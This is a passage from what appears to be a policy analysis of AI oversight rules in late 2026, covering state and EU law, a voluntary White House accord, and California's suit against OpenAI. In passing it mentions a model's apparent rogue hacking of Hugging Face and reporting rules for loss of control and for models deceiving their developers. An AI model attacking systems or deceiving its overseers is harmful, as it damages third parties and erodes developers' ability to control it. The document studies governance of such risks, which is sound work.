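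The government had even less formal authority over GPT-5.6. Axios reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch while officials were still designing the scheme in the June order. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models, so the request probably influenced OpenAI more than its legal force would suggest.

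California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about an internal model without the public learning anything.

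Because of the revenue threshold, a company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., can stay outside the rules for large developers however powerful its research becomes. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

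SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. An earlier version of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped the ban. Illinois has added a law on audits. An audit can give officials better evidence than a company's own report, but they need some other power to act on a bad result.

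California is now asking a court for such a power. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he described as one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is using the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, both much older than SB 53. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the changes would include secure testing and monitoring, with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

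These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. If Bonta wins, a court could control how a company tests models it has never released, which no American AI statute clearly allows. He also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the extent of the violations, so the state is suing partly to find out what happened.

The European Union has the clearest power to restrict a model. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training computation, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or its source code, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that ignores such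 a demand up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a model used only inside an American company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply with the accord.

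| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Duty to report | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | In force | None; sharing is voluntary | None |
| US export controls | In force; used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Developers must apply for a licence where one is required | Can bar foreign users, on disputed legal grounds |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, serious incidents and summaries of internal risk | None |
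| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since August | Notification, documents and serious incidents | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None that a court could enforce | None |

### Whether officials should approve releases

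When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Approving customers one at a time is slow. If officials could clear 50 organisations a day, they would have approved 700 during the 14 days the restriction lasted. The United States has around 50,000 community water systems alone, and clearing them at that rate would take nearly three years. Defenders with a lobbyist in Washington would probably get access before a rural utility did.

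The power to approve models also gives officials leverage over companies. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to watch US citizens or run autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Gizmodo suspects the suspension of Fable 5 had little to do with safety. The earlier dispute doesn't prove this, and the government later restored both models. But Lutnick's letter gave no details, so Anthropic couldn't rebut the case against its model, and officials couldn't show that politics had played no part.

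These are good objections to unexplained decisions about individual customers, but a weaker defence of letting developers judge their own models. A developer earns the revenue from a release and bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong. The critics CNBC cites compare relying on developers to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. Anthropic's August risk report shows that the problem can arise without bad faith. The company had invited reviewers in, but still published an account that they thought understated the trend. Amodei himself wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

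Officials could approve a model once, against a published standard, and let the developer choose its customers. A deadline for the decision would limit how long defenders wait for access, and written reasons would give a company something to challenge in court. Embedded evaluators could supply much of the evidence if officials, rather than the developer, chose them and set the terms for publishing their findings.

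The European procedure has some of these features. The Commission can discuss a problem with the developer first and make the developer's promises binding, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines. The Commission doesn't need to approve each model in advance, so it doesn't delay every launch. Intervening after release may work for a hosted model, but an order to recall published weights would come too late.
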